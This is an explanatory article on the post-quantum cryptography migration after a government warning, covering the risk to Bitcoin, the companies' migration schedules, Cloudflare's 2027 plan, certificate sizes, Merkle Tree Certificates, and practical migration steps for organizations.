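A bitcoin's owner authorizes a payment with an elliptic-curve signature on secp256k1, and the network accepts any valid signature, no matter who made it. A bank that discovers a forged instruction can freeze the account or reverse the transfer, but no one has that power in Bitcoin, so a thief who worked out a private key from the public key could keep the coins.

Many addresses offer some protection because they contain only a hash of the public key. Spending from the address reveals the key, so an attacker has little time to use it unless the owner leaves coins there. The oldest coins, about 1.7 million bitcoin, lack this protection and were worth about $100 billion before the fall.

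Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is the same size as P-256 but has a different equation, so the rumors about P-256 may not apply to it. Torpey notes that nobody has confirmed that the discoveries affect the mathematics Bitcoin uses. Even if Cook's cube-root rumor is true and applies to secp256k1, breaking each key would cost millions of dollars, unless one large computation could serve for many keys. Justin Drake, a Bitcoin security researcher, told people with less than $10 million that they did not need to act. Cook suspects that Drake had made a similar calculation.

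Replacing the signatures would be slow because no company or committee can order an upgrade. Developers have to agree on a design, the people who run the network have to adopt it, and owners then have to move their coins. Taproot, the last major change to Bitcoin's signatures, took almost four years from its proposal in January 2018 to its activation in November 2021. Size is another obstacle. Space on the blockchain is scarce, and even the smallest ML-DSA signature is nearly forty times as long as Bitcoin's newest type, which takes 64 bytes.

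### The developers' response

Nine developers responded to the company statement within a day. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Wuille, Poinsot and colleagues, 2026), they made post-quantum signatures their top priority. They knew of no concrete attack and had "no non-public information", but felt it was time to act.

The Bitcoin developers intend to draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for transactions that do not rely solely on elliptic curves. The drafts will cover a signature scheme, changes to the small programming language that sets the conditions for spending coins, and at least one new way of locking coins. The developers signed as individuals and acknowledge that adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users. Developers had already drafted earlier proposals and discussed how to upgrade. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning, and Who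 Is Upgrading* (Stone, 2026) reports that other networks, including Solana and Zcash, are also hurrying to upgrade.

Before the NSA's warning, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published an assessment pointing out that Anthropic's lattice results do not affect Bitcoin's present signatures or the hash-based ones that developers are considering. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes this assessment.

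### What the price can show

Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told investors that bitcoin's price had become "a prediction market" on whether developers would finish the upgrade before quantum computers arrive. The comparison is useful but limited, because converting a price fall into a probability requires knowing how much value traders expected bitcoin to lose if quantum computers broke its cryptography. If nothing else moved the price, a 14 percent fall would mean traders thought a break was about 14 percentage points more likely if they expected it to make bitcoin worthless, or about 28 points more likely if they expected it to halve the price.

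Neither figure is reliable, because too many other things moved the price. Exchanges sold positions bought with borrowed money, regardless of what anyone believed. A trader who thought secp256k1 was safe could also have sold, expecting others to panic. The price recovered thousands of dollars by the next day, although nobody had published anything new about the curve's strength.

If people trade on a secret, their trades can move the price and give the secret away. Here, that would probably have meant unusual selling before the news became public. The steep fall came after Prince had posted publicly, so it looks like a reaction to his words and the companies' statement.

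The blockchain is a better place to look for evidence of a break, because a thief would have to move coins there. On December 3, four wallets that had been inactive for more than sixteen years each moved 50 bitcoin, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The coins went to newer, more secure types of address, as they would if the owner were worried about theft. A thief could make the same transfers, but each wallet held less than $3 million, and at Cook's prices the coins would have cost more to steal than they were worth.

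## What the eight companies have deployed and scheduled

A company that takes the government's warning seriously should be hurrying its own migration, which outsiders can check without seeing the secret findings. Five of the eight signatories have published completion dates, which range from mid-2027 to 2033, though all eight endorsed the call to move "as soon as possible".

| Company | Post-quantum protection already available | Main known gap | Target for completion |
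|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ML-KEM hybrids for several cloud services; ML-DSA signing in its key-management service | Website certificates | No public date found |
| Anthropic | No public list found | Unknown | Mid-2027, for its own systems |
| Apple | iMessage; ML-KEM hybrids for web connections since iOS 26 | Signatures, including those in iMessage's 2024 design | No public date found |
| Cloudflare | Hybrid key establishment for websites and corporate networks | Website certificates; some links to customers' servers | End of 2027 |
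| Google | ML-KEM hybrids in Chrome since 2024 | Website certificates | 2029 |
| Microsoft | ML-KEM and ML-DSA functions in Windows since November 2025 | Programs that do not yet use them | 2033, as set in August 2025 |
| OpenAI | No public list found | Unknown | Mid-2027, for its own systems |
| Oracle | ML-KEM and ML-DSA in Java since version 24 (March 2025) | Programs that do not yet use them | No public date found |

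The three earliest dates all come from the week of the warning. They belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the discoveries, and Cloudflare, whose chief executive has said publicly that he was briefed. This pattern is better evidence of real concern than the joint statement, because these companies now have to spend money and have deadlines they could miss. It is not conclusive, because Cloudflare sells post-quantum security and the other five companies may have changed their internal schedules without announcing it.

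The dates also cover different amounts of work. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to convert their own systems, and neither has decades of old products to support. Microsoft has to consider other people's Windows machines, some of which run software that its authors no longer maintain. A later date therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft is less worried.

Little is public about what Anthropic and OpenAI have converted so far. Claude and ChatGPT failed when Cloudflare's network went down in November 2025, so at least some of their traffic was passing through Cloudflare's servers, which offered post-quantum key establishment by default. Cloudflare supplied that protection, and it would not have covered traffic inside the two AI companies' data centers.

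Google set its 2029 target in March 2026. In its roadmap that April, Cloudflare (2026) noted that Google was prioritizing authentication over the "harvest now, decrypt later" problem, and inferred that Google feared a capable quantum computer as early as 2030. Google does not appear to have changed the date since the December warning. Chrome's plan to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys next March is narrower, since an authority could presumably comply by switching to a larger curve or to RSA, neither of which would resist a quantum computer.

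### Cloudflare's plan for 2027

In April, Cloudflare moved its deadline up to 2029 because of the new estimates for breaking elliptic curves with a quantum computer. On December 3, Cloudflare (2026) moved it up again, to 2027, and gave "AI-accelerated research" as the reason. It posted the new plan at 7:13 am Eastern time, less than nine hours after the joint statement.

El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) reports that the commitment covers every Cloudflare product and the company's internal infrastructure, not only the content delivery network that Deutscher mentioned. The 2027 deadline leaves just under thirteen months for work that the April roadmap spread over more than two and a half years.

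| Post-quantum authentication for | April 2026 roadmap | Plan as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's connections to customers' own servers | Mid-2026 | – |
| Visitors' connections to Cloudflare | Mid-2027 | Ready to issue certificates by end of March 2027 |
| Cloudflare One, its service for corporate networks | Early 2028 | End of 2027, as part of the whole |
| Everything else | 2029 | End of 2027 |

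Cloudflare seems to have met the first milestone more or less on time. Niederste-Berg reported in *Quantenresistente Authentifizierung* that the company now offered quantum-resistant authentication. The March milestone is less of an acceleration than it looks. Two months before the warning, Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare had already scheduled its new certificates for the first quarter of 2027. In December the company brought forward the rest of the work, which is mostly less visible.

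March is also a deadline for being able to issue certificates, which are useful only if browsers accept them. Cloudflare plans to become a public certificate authority. When Zorz wrote, Cloudflare's applications were pending with the Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla root programs, which determine the authorities a browser or device trusts. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) adds that Chrome has to approve the post-quantum certificates through a separate program. Google, Apple and Microsoft, which run three of the four root programs, signed the statement about supporting organizations through the change, and how quickly they decide on Cloudflare's applications will be an early test of that support.

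Cloudflare will also require its critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography, GeekRadar reports. If its payroll provider still used elliptic curves in late 2027, Cloudflare would have to find another provider, make an exception or miss its target. In April it advised other businesses to assess their critical vendors early. It included banks and utilities as well as software suppliers, because a supplier's failure can harm a customer even if the two never exchange encrypted data.

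Part of Cloudflare's plan depends on others. According to Cloudflare, IPsec, the protocol that links offices and data centers, has a draft standard for post-quantum key establishment but had none for authentication as of April. Cloudflare could write its own version, but the equipment at the other end of a tunnel would have to support it.

Cloudflare can convert its internal systems completely, but it can offer the new protection to its customers' visitors only if their software supports it. According to the April roadmap, a website has to keep accepting old browsers, and nobody can simply turn off the older certificates across the web. "Fully post-quantum" therefore cannot mean that every connection to Cloudflare will be secure by the end of 2027.

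### What the 73 percent figure measures

Cloudflare reports that 73 percent of non-bot connections to its network use post-quantum key establishment, up from just over 65 percent in early April. At that rate, about one percentage point a month, the share would reach 100 percent in early 2029, but the last devices will probably take longer. InternetUA's *Cloudflare прискорює захист інтернету від квантових атак* (2026) notes that the remaining 27 percent still represents millions of devices.

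Most of the people and websites behind that 73 percent did nothing themselves to adopt post-quantum key establishment. Cloudflare switched it on for all its customers' websites in 2022, and browser makers later enabled it in ordinary updates. A florist whose site runs on Cloudflare may be using ML-KEM without knowing it. The figure is therefore good evidence of what a few large companies can achieve with default settings, but little evidence of how much progress organizations have made on systems they run themselves.

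The figure also covers only the connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare may then open a separate connection to the florist's own server to fetch the page. GeekRadar notes that this second connection can still use older methods. If it does, an eavesdropper could record the traffic and store it for later decryption, even though the visitor's browser had used ML-KEM.

Connections protected by post-quantum key exchange still rely on classical certificates to prove the website's identity. If an attacker forges an elliptic-curve signature while the browser is connecting, the browser will complete the key exchange with the attacker instead of the website.

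Authentication lags partly because companies had little reason to hurry. As long as quantum computers were the only threat and looked distant, a post-quantum certificate brought "only effort", as the April roadmap put it. The change also involves more parties. A browser maker and a server operator can agree on a new key exchange, while a new certificate needs an authority to issue it, root programs to accept it and logs to record it. Post-quantum certificates are also much bigger.

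### Why the new certificates are so large

A P-256 public key and signature take 64 bytes each. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, the key takes 1,312 bytes and the signature 2,420, about 20 and 38 times as much. The middle version, ML-DSA-65, takes 1,952 bytes for the key and 3,309 for the signature.

A typical web connection carries two public keys and five signatures. The server sends its own key, signed by a certificate authority, and that authority's key, signed by a root the browser already trusts. It also sends signed receipts from two public logs, which let anyone spot a certificate issued by mistake, and signs the current session.

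| Sent by the server, in bytes | P-256 | ML-DSA-44 | Compact Merkle Tree Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's public key | 64 | 1,312 | 1,312 |
| Authority's signature on it | 64 | 2,420 | – |
| Authority's public key | 64 | 1,312 | – |
| Root's signature on that | 64 | 2,420 | – |
| Two log receipts | 128 | 4,840 | – |
| Signature on this session | 64 | 2,420 | 2,420 |
| Proof that the certificate is in the tree | – | – | 640 |
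| Total | 448 | 14,724 | 4,372 |

Straight replacement would therefore add 14,276 bytes to each new connection, close to the roughly 15 kilobytes that InternetUA gives for setting up a post-quantum connection today. By comparison, including ML-KEM-768 in the key exchange adds 2,272 bytes, split between the two sides.

The extra 14 kilobytes can delay page loading. A server usually starts by sending at most ten packets, about 14,600 bytes, and then waits for the browser to confirm that they have arrived. Even without the certificates' other contents, such as names and dates, the ML-DSA signatures and keys exceed that limit, so the server has to pause. This might add a tenth of a second or more before the page starts to load on a slow mobile connection. A service that handles a billion new connections a day would also send about 14 extra terabytes daily.

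The same problem affects DNSSEC, the system of signatures that lets a computer check that it has been given the right numerical address for a website. Operators try to keep each answer to about 1,232 bytes so that it fits in one packet, and a single ML-DSA-44 signature is almost twice that size. In September, Cloudflare announced in *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC* (2026) that its public lookup service could check such signatures. This helps only when the owner of a web address has signed it with ML-DSA, which few have done so far.

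### How Merkle Tree Certificates save space

Merkle Tree Certificates let a certificate authority sign a large batch of certificates together instead of one at a time. The difficulty is letting a browser verify that a particular certificate was in the batch without sending it the others.

For example, in a batch of four certificates, A, B, C and D, the authority computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each. It then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same with C and D, and hashes those two results together to get a single fingerprint for the whole batch. The authority and another trusted party sign that final fingerprint.

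The browser downloads the signed fingerprint in the background before the user visits site A. When the browser connects, the site sends its certificate, the fingerprint of B and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The browser hashes certificate A, combines the result with B's fingerprint, combines that with the fingerprint for C and D, and checks that the final fingerprint matches the signed one. An impostor would need a different certificate that produces the same final fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find one for a good hash function.

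Doubling the batch adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A batch of about a million certificates needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, for the 640 bytes in the table. The site no longer has to send log receipts either, because the authority publishes the tree and anyone can inspect it. The total is 70 percent less than with ordinary ML-DSA certificates but still nearly ten times the P-256 figure. It leaves plenty of room in the server's first ten packets.

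The saving depends on the browser having a recent signed fingerprint. A laptop unused for three months won't have one, and no browser will have one for a certificate issued a few minutes ago. In those cases the site can use a standalone format, which GeekRadar says may still carry the large signatures. If the authority and the other party both signed with ML-DSA-44, their signatures would add 4,840 bytes and bring the total to 9,212.

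Cloudflare promised in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) to issue these certificates at scale. It has completed a pilot with Chrome and plans to issue the first ones for free. The design is still a draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, and Cloudflare is among its authors. A late change to the draft could force Cloudflare and the browser makers to rework software they have already released.

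### Devices that cannot follow

Phones and other devices that no longer receive updates trust only the root certificates that their makers installed, so a new authority's certificates would produce an error. Zorz reports that Cloudflare agreed to buy trusted root keys from GlobalSign, an established authority, to keep these devices working. They will still check classical signatures, so the purchase will not protect them against a quantum computer.

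InternetUA lists aviation, healthcare and industrial control among the fields that adopt new cryptography slowly. Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg suggested to Help Net Security that such industries send traffic from their older systems through quantum-safe tunnels.

A water company with a pump controller that can't be patched could put a small gateway beside it and another at the control room. The controller would keep using its old protocol, and the gateways would send its traffic through a hybrid tunnel across the public network. Somebody who recorded the traffic between the two sites would get nothing useful, but somebody already inside the pumping station could still read or change it. The tunnel also would not stop the controller from accepting forged firmware, so the company would have to limit who can reach the controller and budget for a replacement.

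New purchases matter because a controller that the company buys in 2027 and keeps for 15 years will still depend on its built-in signature check in 2042. The buyer should also ask how that check works. A device that accepts either an elliptic-curve signature or an ML-DSA one is no safer than one that accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, because an attacker can choose the weaker method. The device must require both signatures, or the owner must be able to turn off elliptic-curve signatures permanently.

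### What an ordinary organization has to do

Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes CryptoLabe, an internal AI tool that finds cryptography throughout the company's code and shows what depends on it. Cloudflare has many specialists, but it still found this inventory difficult enough to build software for it. A regional insurance company with a few hundred staff and no cryptographer would also begin with an inventory.

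A simple text search for "RSA" would miss a lot, because a program may call a library to open a secure connection and leave the choice of algorithm to the library. AI can follow such a call through several programs, but it can also overlook one or report something that isn't there, so an engineer has to check the results. CryptoLabe can't help with products whose code the company doesn't have, so an insurer that buys nearly all its software will have to compile its inventory mainly by asking suppliers.

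The next job is to put the list in order. This one is invented but typical:

| System | What an attacker would gain | How long it matters | Who has to act | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link that carries medical claims between offices | Customers' health records | Decades | Network supplier | First |
| Key that signs updates to the mobile app | Control of customers' phones | Until the key is retired | The insurer and the app stores | First |
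| Customer website | Passwords and policy details | Years | Hosting company | Early, because it is easy |
| Feed of car-insurance prices | Last month's prices | Weeks | Partner companies | Late |
| Door-entry system | Access to the office | Until someone replaces it | Manufacturer | At the next replacement |

Encrypted data is ordered by how long each item has to stay secret. The signing key is near the top because one forgery could do a lot of damage. The April roadmap explains why the two kinds of risk are hard to rank. An attacker with a slow, expensive quantum computer would probably go after a few long-lived keys. One with a fast machine might prefer to decrypt recorded traffic quietly, since forging signatures could reveal that the machine existed. The insurer can't know which attacker it will face, so it needs to start on both lists.

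Hybrid key exchange is usually the easiest improvement. If the hosting company already supports X25519MLKEM768, the insurer may only have to move its website to TLS 1.3 and confirm that the setting is on. The link between its offices could take longer. Cloudflare's hybrid IPsec works with certain Cisco routers running software version 26.1.1 or later and with Fortinet equipment running version 7.6.6 or later, so a company with older software would have to upgrade first. Cloudflare One customers have had post-quantum encryption across the whole service since February (Cloudflare, 2026).

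Most of the remaining work depends on suppliers. The insurer can make post-quantum support a condition of every new contract and ask existing suppliers for a date, but it is too small to impose one. Large customers have more influence. In *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, Cloudflare welcomed the 2030 deadline for federal contractors and noted that government purchasing had helped spread other technologies, including IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. But IPv6 spread slowly. Engineers published it in the 1990s, and only about half of Google's users were connecting over it in 2025.

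After upgrading and testing a system, the insurer still has to switch off the old method. As long as its remote-login server accepts elliptic-curve keys, an attacker who can forge one will use the old method instead of the new one, which is called a downgrade attack. The insurer can prevent this on its own network once every employee's laptop supports the new method.

A public website can't rely on post-quantum certificates alone, because some customers will have old phones that don't support them. Cloudflare proposes a compromise known as "PQ HSTS", in which a browser remembers that a site has offered post-quantum certificates and then refuses anything weaker from it. A customer visiting the site for the first time would still be at risk.

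The insurer's last task is to replace the passwords and access tokens that traveled over the old connections, since someone may have stored them. It should do this after switching the old methods off, because otherwise the new passwords could be captured in the same way. Cloudflare expects the whole process for authentication to take "years, not months", which is hard to reconcile with its own thirteen-month deadline unless much of the work was already under way.

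### The risks of moving too fast

When Chrome introduced post-quantum key exchange in 2024, the larger keys made the browser's opening message too long for one packet. The standards had always allowed for this, but the makers of some servers and firewalls had assumed it would never happen, and their equipment dropped the connection. Google gave company administrators a setting to turn the feature off while they waited for repairs. An organization can find such equipment by testing with a small group of users before it makes the change for everyone.

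New cryptographic code also has new bugs. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, contained a division whose running time depended slightly on the secret key. They could recover a key within hours on some devices by timing many operations. The mathematics of Kyber was sound, and developers fixed the code. Such bugs are a good reason to use a well-tested library instead of writing one to meet a deadline. They are also another reason to use hybrids, since the elliptic-curve half would still have protected the traffic.

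Some companies deployed post-quantum cryptography before there was a standard to follow. A 2023 IPsec specification allowed equipment to combine up to seven additional key exchanges but did not specify which algorithms to use. Several vendors chose their own, and the draft that settled which ones to use appeared only in late 2025. As a result, Cloudflare's service still could not set up a post-quantum tunnel with Palo Alto Networks equipment as of April 2026. Early customers of such products may have to upgrade twice.

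Replacing certificates in a hurry can take a website offline, because browsers refuse the connection if even one certificate is missing or misconfigured. Automation reduces the risk, and website owners will soon need it anyway. Browser makers and certificate authorities agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a new certificate from 200 days to 100 on March 15, 2027. Chrome is due to stop trusting the P-256 authority keys on the same day.

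Cloudflare says site owners will be able to manage old and new certificates together and won't be forced to switch on a particular day. It also plans to use an automatic renewal signal to replace certificates across millions of sites in the background, and to publish a live dashboard of the system's health.

These precautions will matter because so many sites depend on Cloudflare. The company justified becoming a certificate authority partly by arguing that a few issuers already supply most of the web's certificates, so one failure could spread widely. Another large issuer would reduce that dependence, but many customers would then get their certificates, traffic handling and often DNS from the same company. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 began when a routine change to a database's permissions made an internal file too large for the software that read it. Engineers took hours to restore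 normal service. A mistake in a cryptographic upgrade could spread through the same network just as quickly, so the safest way to meet the 2027 deadline is to convert a small share of the traffic at a time and keep a tested way to reverse the change.
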